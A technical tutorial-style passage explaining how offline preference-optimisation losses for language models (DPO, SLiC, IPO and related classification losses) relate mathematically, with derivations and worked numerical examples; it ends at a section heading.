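# How offline preference-optimisation losses for language models relate to one another

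## Training a language model on preference pairs

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on prompts that each come with two answers and a label marking the better one. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Two closely related methods are Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues adapted to human preferences in *SLiC-HF* (2023), and Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO).

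The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works, but it requires keeping several large networks in memory and repeatedly sampling new answers during training. Offline methods instead use ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it. Lambert also credits SLiC-HF as the first modern method of this kind, though it was never widely adopted.

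### From tokens to preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer, π(y|x). The model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and researchers call that distribution a policy, a word they borrow from reinforcement learning. The product over a few hundred tokens is astronomically small, so everyone works with its (natural) logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

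log π(y|x) = Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.60. Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) therefore divides the sum by the number of tokens, while DPO and SLiC use the sum itself.

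A preference pair is a preferred answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt, usually written y_w and y_l for "winner" and "loser". For the Reddit summarisation data that Zhao and colleagues used, human raters compared two summaries of a forum post and picked the better one. The dataset contains 64,000 such judgements, on summaries from several models. A strong language model now often does the judging instead. Some datasets are built without any judging. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

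Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to answer prompts by imitating good examples, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model as the reference model, π_ref, and compare the policy with it during training. When the fine-tuned model behind a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute to imitate the preferred answers.

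Three quantities describe how the two models treat a pair. The policy gap is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, under the policy. The reference gap is the same difference under the reference model. The log-ratio difference, ρ, is the policy gap minus the reference gap:

ρ = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −43 and the rejected answer −37. The reference gap is −6, so the rejected answer is about 400 times as likely as the preferred one. After some training, the policy gives −40 and −38, a policy gap of −2. Then ρ = −2 − (−6) = 4. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so ρ is 0 for every pair.

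As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, a positive ρ means that the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are higher under the policy than under the reference model, but the policy may still be more likely to produce the rejected answer. In the example, training has shifted the odds toward the preferred answer, yet the rejected answer is still about seven times as likely. In practice, Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs.

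### The objective and its exact solution

The reference model owes its place to the objective behind RLHF. Let r(x, y) be a reward, a number that grows with the quality of answer y. For each prompt, the objective is to choose the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so without the penalty, training would push the policy toward poor answers that the reward model scores highly. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy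 could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over answers drawn from π, so they combine into one average of r − β·log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals the average of log[π / (π_ref·exp(r/β))]. The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible answers. Dividing the denominator by Z(x), and compensating outside the logarithm, leaves a KL divergence between π and the normalised denominator, minus log Z(x). No choice of policy affects Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. Hence the optimum is

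π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

or π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) for short. The best policy is the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference model gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2, while A has reward 0 and B has reward 1. A's weight is 0.8·exp(0) = 0.8 and B's is 0.2·exp(1/β), which gives the following optimal policies:

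| β | exp(1/β) | Optimal probability of A | Optimal probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β moves it towards the response with the highest reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy scores higher than either extreme. Staying at the reference model gives an average reward of 0.2 with no penalty. Always answering B gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of about 0.30.

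For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every text the model might write. The derivation also allows any distribution whatever as the policy, and a network with finitely many weights may not be able to represent the best one. RLHF approaches π* by trial and error. The offline methods exploit a rearrangement of the formula instead:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

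The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The difference in rewards is therefore β times the difference between the answers' log-ratios, where each log-ratio compares the optimal policy with the reference model. In the example with β = 0.5, the odds of B against A rise from 0.25 under the reference model to 1.85 under the optimal policy, a factor of 7.39. The logarithm of that factor is 2, and β times 2 is 1, which is the difference between the two rewards. A policy and its reference model thus imply a reward for every answer, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding this constant changes neither the optimal policy nor the preference probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model.

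### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters supply comparisons, not rewards. Something has to connect the two, and the usual choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a scalar reward and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward is preferred with probability 0.73, and if they differ by 3, with probability 0.95. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats another is the difference between their rewards. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

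The assumption restricts the strength of preferences as well as their order. If raters prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, the log-odds are 1 for each pair and must add, so raters must prefer A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Raters with circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) break this rule, but so do raters who choose A over C only 60 per cent of the time, even though their ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network cannot fix this mismatch, because it results from describing each answer by a single number.

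### Classification and surrogate losses

Predicting which of two answers a rater preferred is a binary classification problem. A binary classifier computes a real-valued score from an input and predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. Multiplying the score by the true label gives a quantity z that is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. For preference pairs, if the preferred answer always comes first in the subtraction, the true label is always +1 and z is the score itself, up to scale.

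The natural measure of failure is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, so its average is the error rate. It is a poor training objective because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. A small change to the weights usually leaves the loss unchanged, which gives a training algorithm no direction to follow. Minimising it by other methods is also hard in general. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) notes that finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case.

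The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to minimise and still penalises scores with the wrong sign. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) explains that convex, or bowl-shaped, surrogates are appealing because, when the score is linear in the parameters, the average loss is also convex and any local minimum is a global one. This guarantee does not carry over to DPO or SLiC, because a language model's log-probabilities are far from linear in its weights. A surrogate that decreases at z = 0 still pushes the score of an undecided pair in the right direction, and *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) requires this property of every loss in its family.

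Logistic regression derives its surrogate loss from a probability model. It computes a linear score w·v + b from an input vector v, with weights w and an offset b, and takes σ of that score as the probability of the label +1. The observed label, +1 or −1, then has probability σ(z), where z is the label times the score. Maximum likelihood minimises the sum of −log σ(z) over the training examples, and −log σ(z) is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)). This loss is always positive. If some choice of weights and offset classifies every training example correctly, doubling both lowers the loss further, so no finite solution is best.

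The support vector machine begins with geometry. When a hyperplane can separate two classes of points, infinitely many usually can, and Cortes and Vapnik choose the one that leaves the widest empty corridor, or margin, between the classes. They fix the scale by requiring z ≥ 1 for every training point. The corridor then has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so the widest corridor belongs to the shortest w. Only the points on the edge of the corridor, the support vectors, determine the answer; one could delete all the others and get the same hyperplane. For classes that overlap, the soft-margin version lets a point fall short of z = 1 and charges for the shortfall. With a linear charge, the machine minimises

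½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − z),

where C sets the price of a shortfall relative to a longer w. The function max(0, 1 − z) is the hinge loss. Points inside the corridor or on the wrong side of it now count as support vectors as well, while points beyond the edge still contribute nothing. The norm penalty ½‖w‖² is as much a part of the machine as the hinge. Without it, multiplying w by a large number would carry every correctly classified point past z = 1 at no cost, and the number 1 would say nothing about the width of the corridor.

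The squared loss, (z − 1)², comes from ordinary regression. It treats the labels +1 and −1 as numerical targets and penalises scores both above and below them. Comparing the three losses at four scores is enough to distinguish them.

| Loss | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−z)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, (z − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

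All three losses are larger for a wrong prediction (z = −1) than for an undecided one (z = 0), but they differ on pairs the classifier already gets right. At z = 3, the logistic loss still falls slightly as the score grows, while the hinge loss is flat from z = 1 onwards. The squared loss is as large at z = 3 as at z = −1, and minimising it pushes the score back towards 1.

### Terms and letters

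Tang and colleagues call a method offline if its dataset does not come from interaction with the model being trained. The preference pairs stay the same as the policy changes, and other models may have written the answers, possibly years earlier. An online method samples new answers from the current policy during training and has them judged.

Papers often use the same letters for different quantities. Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, as above. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) separates β from the slope γ, which multiplies the score inside a loss. For a loss that acts on the log-ratio difference ρ, this gives z = γρ. DPO sets γ = β, so papers on DPO alone seldom distinguish the two. The target margin δ is the unscaled score at which z reaches 1, so δ = 1/γ. With Liu and colleagues' default of γ = 0.05, a hinge loss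 on ρ falls to zero only when ρ reaches 20.

| Letter | Meaning | Conflicting uses |
|---|---|---|
| β | Strength of the KL penalty | Wills and colleagues write τ for it; Zhao and colleagues use β for a margin in one formula and δ in another |
| γ | Slope of the loss | Meng and colleagues use γ for a target margin |
| δ | Target margin | Often absent, with 1/γ or 1/β in its place |
| ρ | Log-ratio difference | Liu and colleagues use ρ for a model that ranks two answers |

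*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) follows the usual convention of writing τ for the strength of the KL penalty, which puts the minimum of the IPO loss at ρ = 1/(2τ). Tang and colleagues write the same squared loss as (βρ − 1)², with its minimum at ρ = 1/β. The two agree when β = 2τ, so a value copied from one formula into the other without conversion will be off by a factor of two.

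### Three questions about the losses

Liu and colleagues describe DPO as a logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as "almost" a support vector machine. Both comparisons need checking, including whether "almost" is the right qualifier for SLiC.

The paper that presents a unified view of DPO and SLiC also proposes drawing training pairs by rejection sampling, which randomly keeps or discards candidate answers so that those kept resemble draws from π*. One can tell from the formulas whether the unification depends on the sampler or the sampler is a separate decision about data.

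Lambert holds that the choice of algorithm affects the final model far less than the starting model and the data do. Meng and colleagues report that their method, SimPO, beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to everyday instructions. But SimPO keeps DPO's logistic loss and changes the score that goes into it, dropping the reference model, averaging over tokens and adding a target margin. The gap therefore does not show that the shape of the loss made the difference.

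## DPO and SLiC as two classifiers of the same score

DPO's loss is derived from the Bradley–Terry model and the formula that expresses a reward in terms of its optimal policy. SLiC's loss has no such derivation; Zhao and colleagues chose a ranking loss because it was simple and suited pairwise judgements. The two losses are similar enough that Liu and colleagues treat them as one classifier with two penalties, and one change to SLiC makes that description exact.

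### Deriving the DPO loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Writing each reward in terms of the optimal policy π* turns this into

σ( β·log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β·log Z(x) − β·log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − β·log Z(x) ).

The two β·log Z(x) terms cancel, which removes the intractable sum over all possible texts. The formula no longer contains the reward either. If y₁ is the preferred answer, the remaining expression is σ(βρ), where ρ is the log-ratio difference of the optimal policy.

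Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy they are training in the place of π* and choose its weights by maximum likelihood. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

If a pair has a policy gap of −2 and a reference gap of −6, then ρ = 4. At β = 0.1, DPO's default, the policy implies a probability of σ(0.4) = 0.60 for the recorded preference. The DPO loss is 0.51, down from log 2 = 0.69 at the start of training.

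RLHF developers already fit their reward models with the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). DPO uses the same loss but replaces the output of a separate reward network with β·log(π/π_ref), so the policy itself is the classifier. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality as long as the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, because every reward function can then be written in exactly one way as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

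The cancellation depends on the data being comparisons. If raters had graded answers one at a time, with σ(r(x, y)) as the probability of a good grade, log Z(x) would remain in the formula. Z(x) also cancels for full rankings of several answers. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for them from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

### A logistic regression with a fixed slope and no bias

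*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* treats DPO as a standard classifier. The input is a prompt with two answers, the label is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the rater preferred, and the score is βρ. The sign of the score is the prediction. A score of 0 counts as half correct, so an untrained policy, for which every ρ is 0, has an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent.

An ordinary logistic regression would estimate a slope and an offset (the "bias"), but Liu and colleagues point out that DPO fixes the slope and sets the offset to zero. An offset would favour whichever answer comes first in the subtraction. Since the preferred answer always comes first, training could push the loss towards zero by raising the offset, without learning anything about the answers.

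The slope β is fixed because the data could not determine it. If β doubles, a flexible policy can halve every ρ and make the same predictions. The chosen β therefore sets how far the policy has to move to express a given preference. If raters prefer one answer 73 per cent of the time, βρ should equal 1. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, ρ is 2, a 7-fold change in the odds relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1, ρ is 10, a 22,000-fold change.

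Textbook logistic regression also has a score that is linear in its parameters. DPO meets this condition when a prompt has a short list of possible answers and the policy has one free parameter for each, because ρ is then a difference of two parameters plus a constant. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the DPO problem is convex in this case. The problem has a unique solution when the reference model and the distribution that supplies the pairs both give every answer a positive probability.

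In a neural network, ρ is not linear in the weights. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces each pair's score with its linear approximation at the starting weights, which reduces the DPO loss exactly to logistic regression. The input vector for a pair is the gradient of its score, and there is no constant term because ρ starts at 0. DPO therefore matches logistic regression closely early in training, and less closely as the weights move away from their starting values.

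### SLiC's hinge on the policy gap

The original version of SLiC ranked a model's candidate outputs by their similarity to a human-written text. Zhao and colleagues substituted human preference for similarity. Their loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ·log π(y_t|x).

The first term falls to zero once the policy gap reaches the margin δ. The second is the usual supervised loss on a target text y_t, with weight λ. The target can be the human-written answer from the fine-tuning data or the best-ranked of several sampled answers. Zhao and colleagues include this term to keep the policy near the fine-tuned model, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but without a second copy of the model in memory. In earlier work on SLiC, a KL penalty had performed about as well.

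They set δ to 1, so the first term is zero once the preferred answer is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues write the same hinge as max(0, 1 − γ·(policy gap)) with γ = 1/δ. The two forms differ by a constant factor of δ, which affects only the size of the training steps and the balance with the supervised term. Liu and colleagues' default γ of 0.05 gives a margin of 20, which is a likelihood ratio of about 485 million, or a factor of 1.65 per token over a 40-token summary.

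In this form the difference from DPO is easy to see. DPO's score is γρ, whereas SLiC's is γ times the policy gap, with no reference model in it. Liu and colleagues bring the two into line by dividing each of SLiC's probabilities by the reference model's, which gives the normalised hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − γρ).

This loss classifies the same score as DPO. SLiC as Zhao and colleagues published it does so only when the reference model assigns equal probability to the two answers in a pair.

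### Dividing by the reference model gives each pair its own margin

Since ρ is the policy gap minus the reference gap, one can rearrange the normalised hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − γρ) = γ·max(0, (1/γ + reference gap) − policy gap).

This is SLiC's hinge with a margin of 1/γ plus the reference gap, which varies by pair. With γ = 0.05, a pair with a reference gap of −6 has a margin of 14, and a pair with a reference gap of +6 has a margin of 26. Both policy gaps must rise by 20 from their starting values. Under SLiC's fixed margin of 20, both must reach 20, which takes a rise of 26 for the first pair and 14 for the second. A pair that starts with a gap of 25 initially contributes nothing to SLiC's hinge term.

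Answer length is one reason to prefer the varying margin. Suppose the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 0.5. The pair's policy gap then starts about 50 lower because of length alone. SLiC's hinge counts the whole 50 as a shortfall, whereas the normalised hinge starts this pair at ρ = 0, like every other pair.

The margin can also be negative. If γ = 1 and the reference gap is −6, the margin is −5, so the loss reaches zero when the policy gap is −5, where the rejected answer is still e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the preferred one. DPO has a softer version of this property. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, reference gap − policy gap), a hinge whose margin is the reference gap alone.

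The constant 1/γ disappears in that limit, which changes the loss at the start of training. In a blog post, *Continued musing on DPO*, Kyunghyun Cho writes a hinge version of DPO without the constant and correctly observes that a policy initialised from the reference model starts with zero loss and has almost nothing to learn. The original DPO loss starts at log 2 for every pair, with half its maximum slope, not very close to zero as Cho claims. The normalised hinge, which keeps the constant, starts at a loss of 1 with its full slope.

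Cho's post also gives the reference gap its own coefficient. Setting this coefficient to 0 recovers SLiC's score, and setting it equal to the policy gap's coefficient recovers DPO's. Cho argues for tuning it, reasoning that two reference models can rank answers identically but differ in how sharply they separate them, and that a method meant to rank answers should not depend on this sharpness. One counterargument is that the reference model's actual probabilities matter in the KL-penalised objective, where changing the coefficient amounts to replacing the reference model with a flattened or sharpened copy.

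### Where the support vector machine analogy breaks down

Liu and colleagues call SLiC "almost" a support vector machine because of two minor differences, its supervised term and its procedure for making pairs. Even the normalised hinge loss differs from a support vector machine in two larger ways.

Neither hinge loss includes the norm penalty ½‖w‖² used in a support vector machine, so neither margin measures the geometric gap between classes. Here 1/γ is a threshold on log-probabilities that a developer sets by hand, and the loss does not favour small weights among the policies that clear it. Something else has to keep the policy from drifting, such as SLiC's supervised term or the hinge's zero gradient once a pair clears its threshold.

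The score is also nonlinear in the weights. A support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of its support vectors, but a language model's weights have no such formula. A pair beyond its threshold currently contributes no gradient, but it may have shaped the weights earlier, and later updates on other pairs can push its score back below the threshold. Pairs with non-zero gradients are therefore support vectors only by analogy. Surprisingly, the clearest link to a true support vector machine is through DPO. In the linearised model of *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, the direction that maximises the smallest score over all pairs is the solution of a hard-margin machine, which allows no shortfalls.

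SLiC's supervised term has no counterpart in the support vector machine, since it acts on single texts rather than pairs. The term seems to matter little in practice. Liu and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 500, saw hardly any change in their results, and dropped it.

Lastly, SLiC's pairs are not independent examples. In the main version of the method, Zhao and colleagues sample eight answers from the fine-tuned model and run a knockout tournament judged by a trained ranking model. The seven matches give seven pairs. The overall winner is the preferred answer in three of them, so the training set leans towards high-ranked answers. This lack of independence affects the data but not the loss. Zhao and colleagues also test a "direct" version that uses the human-labelled pairs as they are.

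Calling SLiC "almost a support vector machine" therefore overstates the similarity. SLiC uses the same hinge loss but omits the penalty on the norm of the weights, which is what makes the margin meaningful in a support vector machine.

### Closer ancestors in document ranking

Research on search engines produced methods more similar to DPO and SLiC. The ranking SVM, which Ralf Herbrich and colleagues and later Thorsten Joachims developed around 2000, applies the hinge loss to the difference between the scores of two documents. It keeps the ordinary SVM's norm penalty and linear score but has no offset, for the same reason that DPO has none. RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues published in 2005, applies the logistic loss to the difference between two scores from a neural network.

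Yang and colleagues connect DPO to the learning-to-rank literature. A reward model in RLHF is essentially RankNet with answers in place of documents, and DPO uses the same loss with β·log(π/π_ref) as the score. Cho's post traces the hinge-loss version to a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert, Jason Weston and colleagues, which proposed pairwise ranking as an alternative to the log loss.

DPO differs substantially from RankNet because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. RankNet can give a document any score without affecting the other scores, whereas DPO can't raise the probability of some answers without lowering that of others, including answers no rater has seen. Their purposes also differ, since the user of a document ranker wants the ranking, while a developer who trains with DPO wants the text the policy generates and has little use for its rankings of pairs.

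### Two pairs on which the losses disagree

Two invented pairs, with γ = δ = 1, show how much the reference model matters. In pair A, the policy gap is −1 and the reference gap is −3, so ρ = 2. The rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one under the policy, down from 20 times under the reference model. In pair B, the policy gap is 2 and the reference gap is 3, so ρ = −1. The preferred answer is 7 times as likely as the rejected one under the policy, down from 20 times under the reference model.

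The slopes below are derivatives of the loss with respect to the policy gap. A negative slope means that training widens the gap.

| Loss | Pair A: loss | Pair A: slope | Pair B: loss | Pair B: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic on ρ (DPO) | 0.127 | −0.12 | 1.313 | −0.73 |
| Normalised hinge on ρ | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Squared on ρ (IPO) | 1 | +2 | 4 | −4 |
| Hinge on the policy gap (SLiC, without its supervised term) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

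DPO and the normalised hinge classify pair A as correctly ordered and pair B as wrongly ordered, while SLiC's hinge does the reverse. This difference is far larger than the one between the logistic and hinge shapes, and it comes entirely from the reference gap. SLiC's result is the right one if what matters is which answer the policy is more likely to write, since in pair A that is still the rejected answer. The KL-penalised objective supports DPO's result, because it implies that the answer with the higher reward should gain on its rival relative to the reference model, and in pair B that answer has lost ground.

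On pair A, the logistic loss still pushes the gap wider, the normalised hinge has stopped, and the squared loss pulls the gap back.

For a loss f applied to z = γρ, the gradient with respect to the policy's weights is

γ·f′(γρ)·[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

The expression in square brackets is the same for every loss in the table, including SLiC's hinge, because the reference model is frozen and has no gradient. For a given policy and pair, the shape of the loss and the presence of a reference model therefore affect the update only through a single number, which sets the update's size and sign along a shared direction. Differences between methods build up because that number varies from pair to pair and from step to step.

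On the first training step, every ρ is 0, so each loss on ρ gives all pairs the same weight: γ/2 for the logistic loss, γ for the normalised hinge and 2γ for the squared loss. SLiC's hinge instead gives full weight to pairs whose initial gap is below the margin and no weight to the rest.

In DPO the weight is γσ(−γρ), which shrinks as a pair's score improves. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate if this weight is removed. Removing it amounts to minimising −γρ, which falls without limit as the gap widens. The normalised hinge follows the same line, shifted up by 1, until γρ = 1, where it becomes flat. The hinge therefore stops rewarding a wider gap abruptly at that point, while DPO reduces the reward gradually.

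### A family of losses

Tang and colleagues generalise this pattern with Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO), which minimises the average of f(βρ), where f can be any suitable function from the binary classification literature. They list six such functions, three of which matched existing methods at the time. The last three columns of the table below give each function's slope for a badly misclassified pair, an undecided pair and a comfortably correct pair.

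| Loss | f(z) | Existing method | Slope at z = −5 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | DPO | −0.99 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | −12 | −2 | +2 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | None | −148 | −1 | −0.14 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | None | −12 | −2 | 0 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | None | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.03 |

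The entry for SLiC needs a correction. Tang and colleagues mention that they leave out its supervised term, but they also apply the hinge to ρ, which makes it Liu and colleagues' normalised hinge and not the loss that Zhao and colleagues published. IPO belongs in the table because of its formula, although its derivation does not use the Bradley–Terry model.

For pairs that are already correct, the six losses fall into three groups, as pair A suggests. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep pushing z up, with a slope that fades as z grows. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop pushing at z = 1, and only the squared loss pushes z back down above that point. This difference determines how strongly each loss holds the policy near the reference model.

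The losses group differently on pairs that are badly wrong. AdaBoost's exponential loss has a slope of −148 at z = −5, so a few mislabelled pairs could dominate a training step. The slopes of the logistic and hinge losses never exceed 1 in magnitude. The Savage loss has a slope near zero for such pairs, which is why its inventors recommended it for data with outliers.

The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues describe GPO as a family of convex losses. It never exceeds 1, whereas a convex function that decreases anywhere must grow without bound as z decreases. Its second derivative is negative for every z below −log 2, or about −0.69.

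This slip matters little. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference optimisation does not need convexity. It starts from proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. DPO's log loss is proper, and the KL divergence in DPO's objective is the measure of distance associated with that loss. The paper shows that one can replace these ingredients with other proper losses, and Bradley–Terry with other models of human choice, including models in which people may decline to choose. Some of the resulting losses are not convex. The Savage loss also derives from a proper loss, since it equals (1 − σ(z))², the squared error of the predicted probability, and squared error is proper. The paper's argument is almost entirely theoretical, supported only by a toy experiment.

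### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

Tang and colleagues also generalise the claim that DPO skips the reward model without changing the optimal policy. For any f in the family, one could train a reward model by minimising the average of f(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) and then find the optimal KL-penalised policy for that reward, or one could minimise the average of f(βρ) directly. They prove that the global minimiser is the same policy either way.

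The proof is a change of variables. Every reward can be written as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards, so the two problems are equivalent. The argument doesn't use convexity, so it also covers the Savage loss. Different choices of f can still lead to different policies, because each f has its own best reward and the theorem matches each reward with its own policy.

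Most of the conditions concern the global minimiser. It has to exist, and it has to be unique for "the same policy" to mean anything. If a dataset contains a single pair and raters always choose the same answer, the logistic loss keeps falling as ρ grows, and no policy that gives both answers a positive probability minimises it. Even when a minimiser exists, real data rarely make it unique, because two labelled answers to a prompt determine only one difference in reward and leave all the other texts the model might write unconstrained. Yang and colleagues explicitly require the comparisons for each prompt to link all the answers into one connected network, so that agreement on pairs implies agreement on whole policies.

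The proof also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show what can happen when it can't, using an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. It starts at θ = 0, where the probabilities are equal. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C.

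Raters prefer A to C, so DPO increases θ, which makes B, the best answer, less likely. If β = 10 and every comparison is between A and C, θ settles at 0.1 and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. The data in this example are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so noise and inconsistent raters cannot explain the failure. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, with distance weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If most comparisons had been between A and B, θ would have decreased.

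*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal solutions even when the policy class is restricted. This appears to contradict the result of Gopalan and colleagues, but the two results concern different comparisons. The equivalence holds if the reward model is limited to rewards that some available policy could represent, because it then has the same error as DPO. Gopalan and colleagues compare DPO with a policy optimised for the true reward. Using a separate reward network can come closer to that ideal because the policy's limitations do not restrict which rewards the network can learn.

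Yang and colleagues go further and claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the reference gap exceeds −Δr/β for every pair, where Δr is the true reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Their formulas do not support a claim this strong. The optimal RLHF policy has a policy gap equal to the reference gap plus Δr/β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected DPO loss is minimised at ρ = Δr/β, which gives the same policy. For example, a reference gap of −6 with Δr/β = 4 violates the condition, yet the optimal policy gap is −2 under both methods.

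The condition determines whether that shared optimum makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. In this example it does not, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF has the same outcome, which they regard as a legitimate trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They also warn that DPO's gradient fades before the policy gap can turn positive, which would leave the preferred answer less likely. The severity of this problem depends on β and the reference gap. At β = 0.1 and a reference gap of −6, the factor σ(−βρ) is still 0.35 when the policy gap reaches zero. With the same β and a reference gap of −100, it would be 0.00005, and training on that pair would have nearly stopped long before the two answers became equally likely.

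## What each loss learns from ideal data

The result of real training depends on the loss, the amount of data and when training stops. Statistical learning theory isolates the effect of the loss by considering an ideal case, in which comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each pair whatever score minimises the average loss. Raters still disagree in this case, so each pair has a probability, η, that a rater prefers the first answer to the second.

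### The best score for one pair

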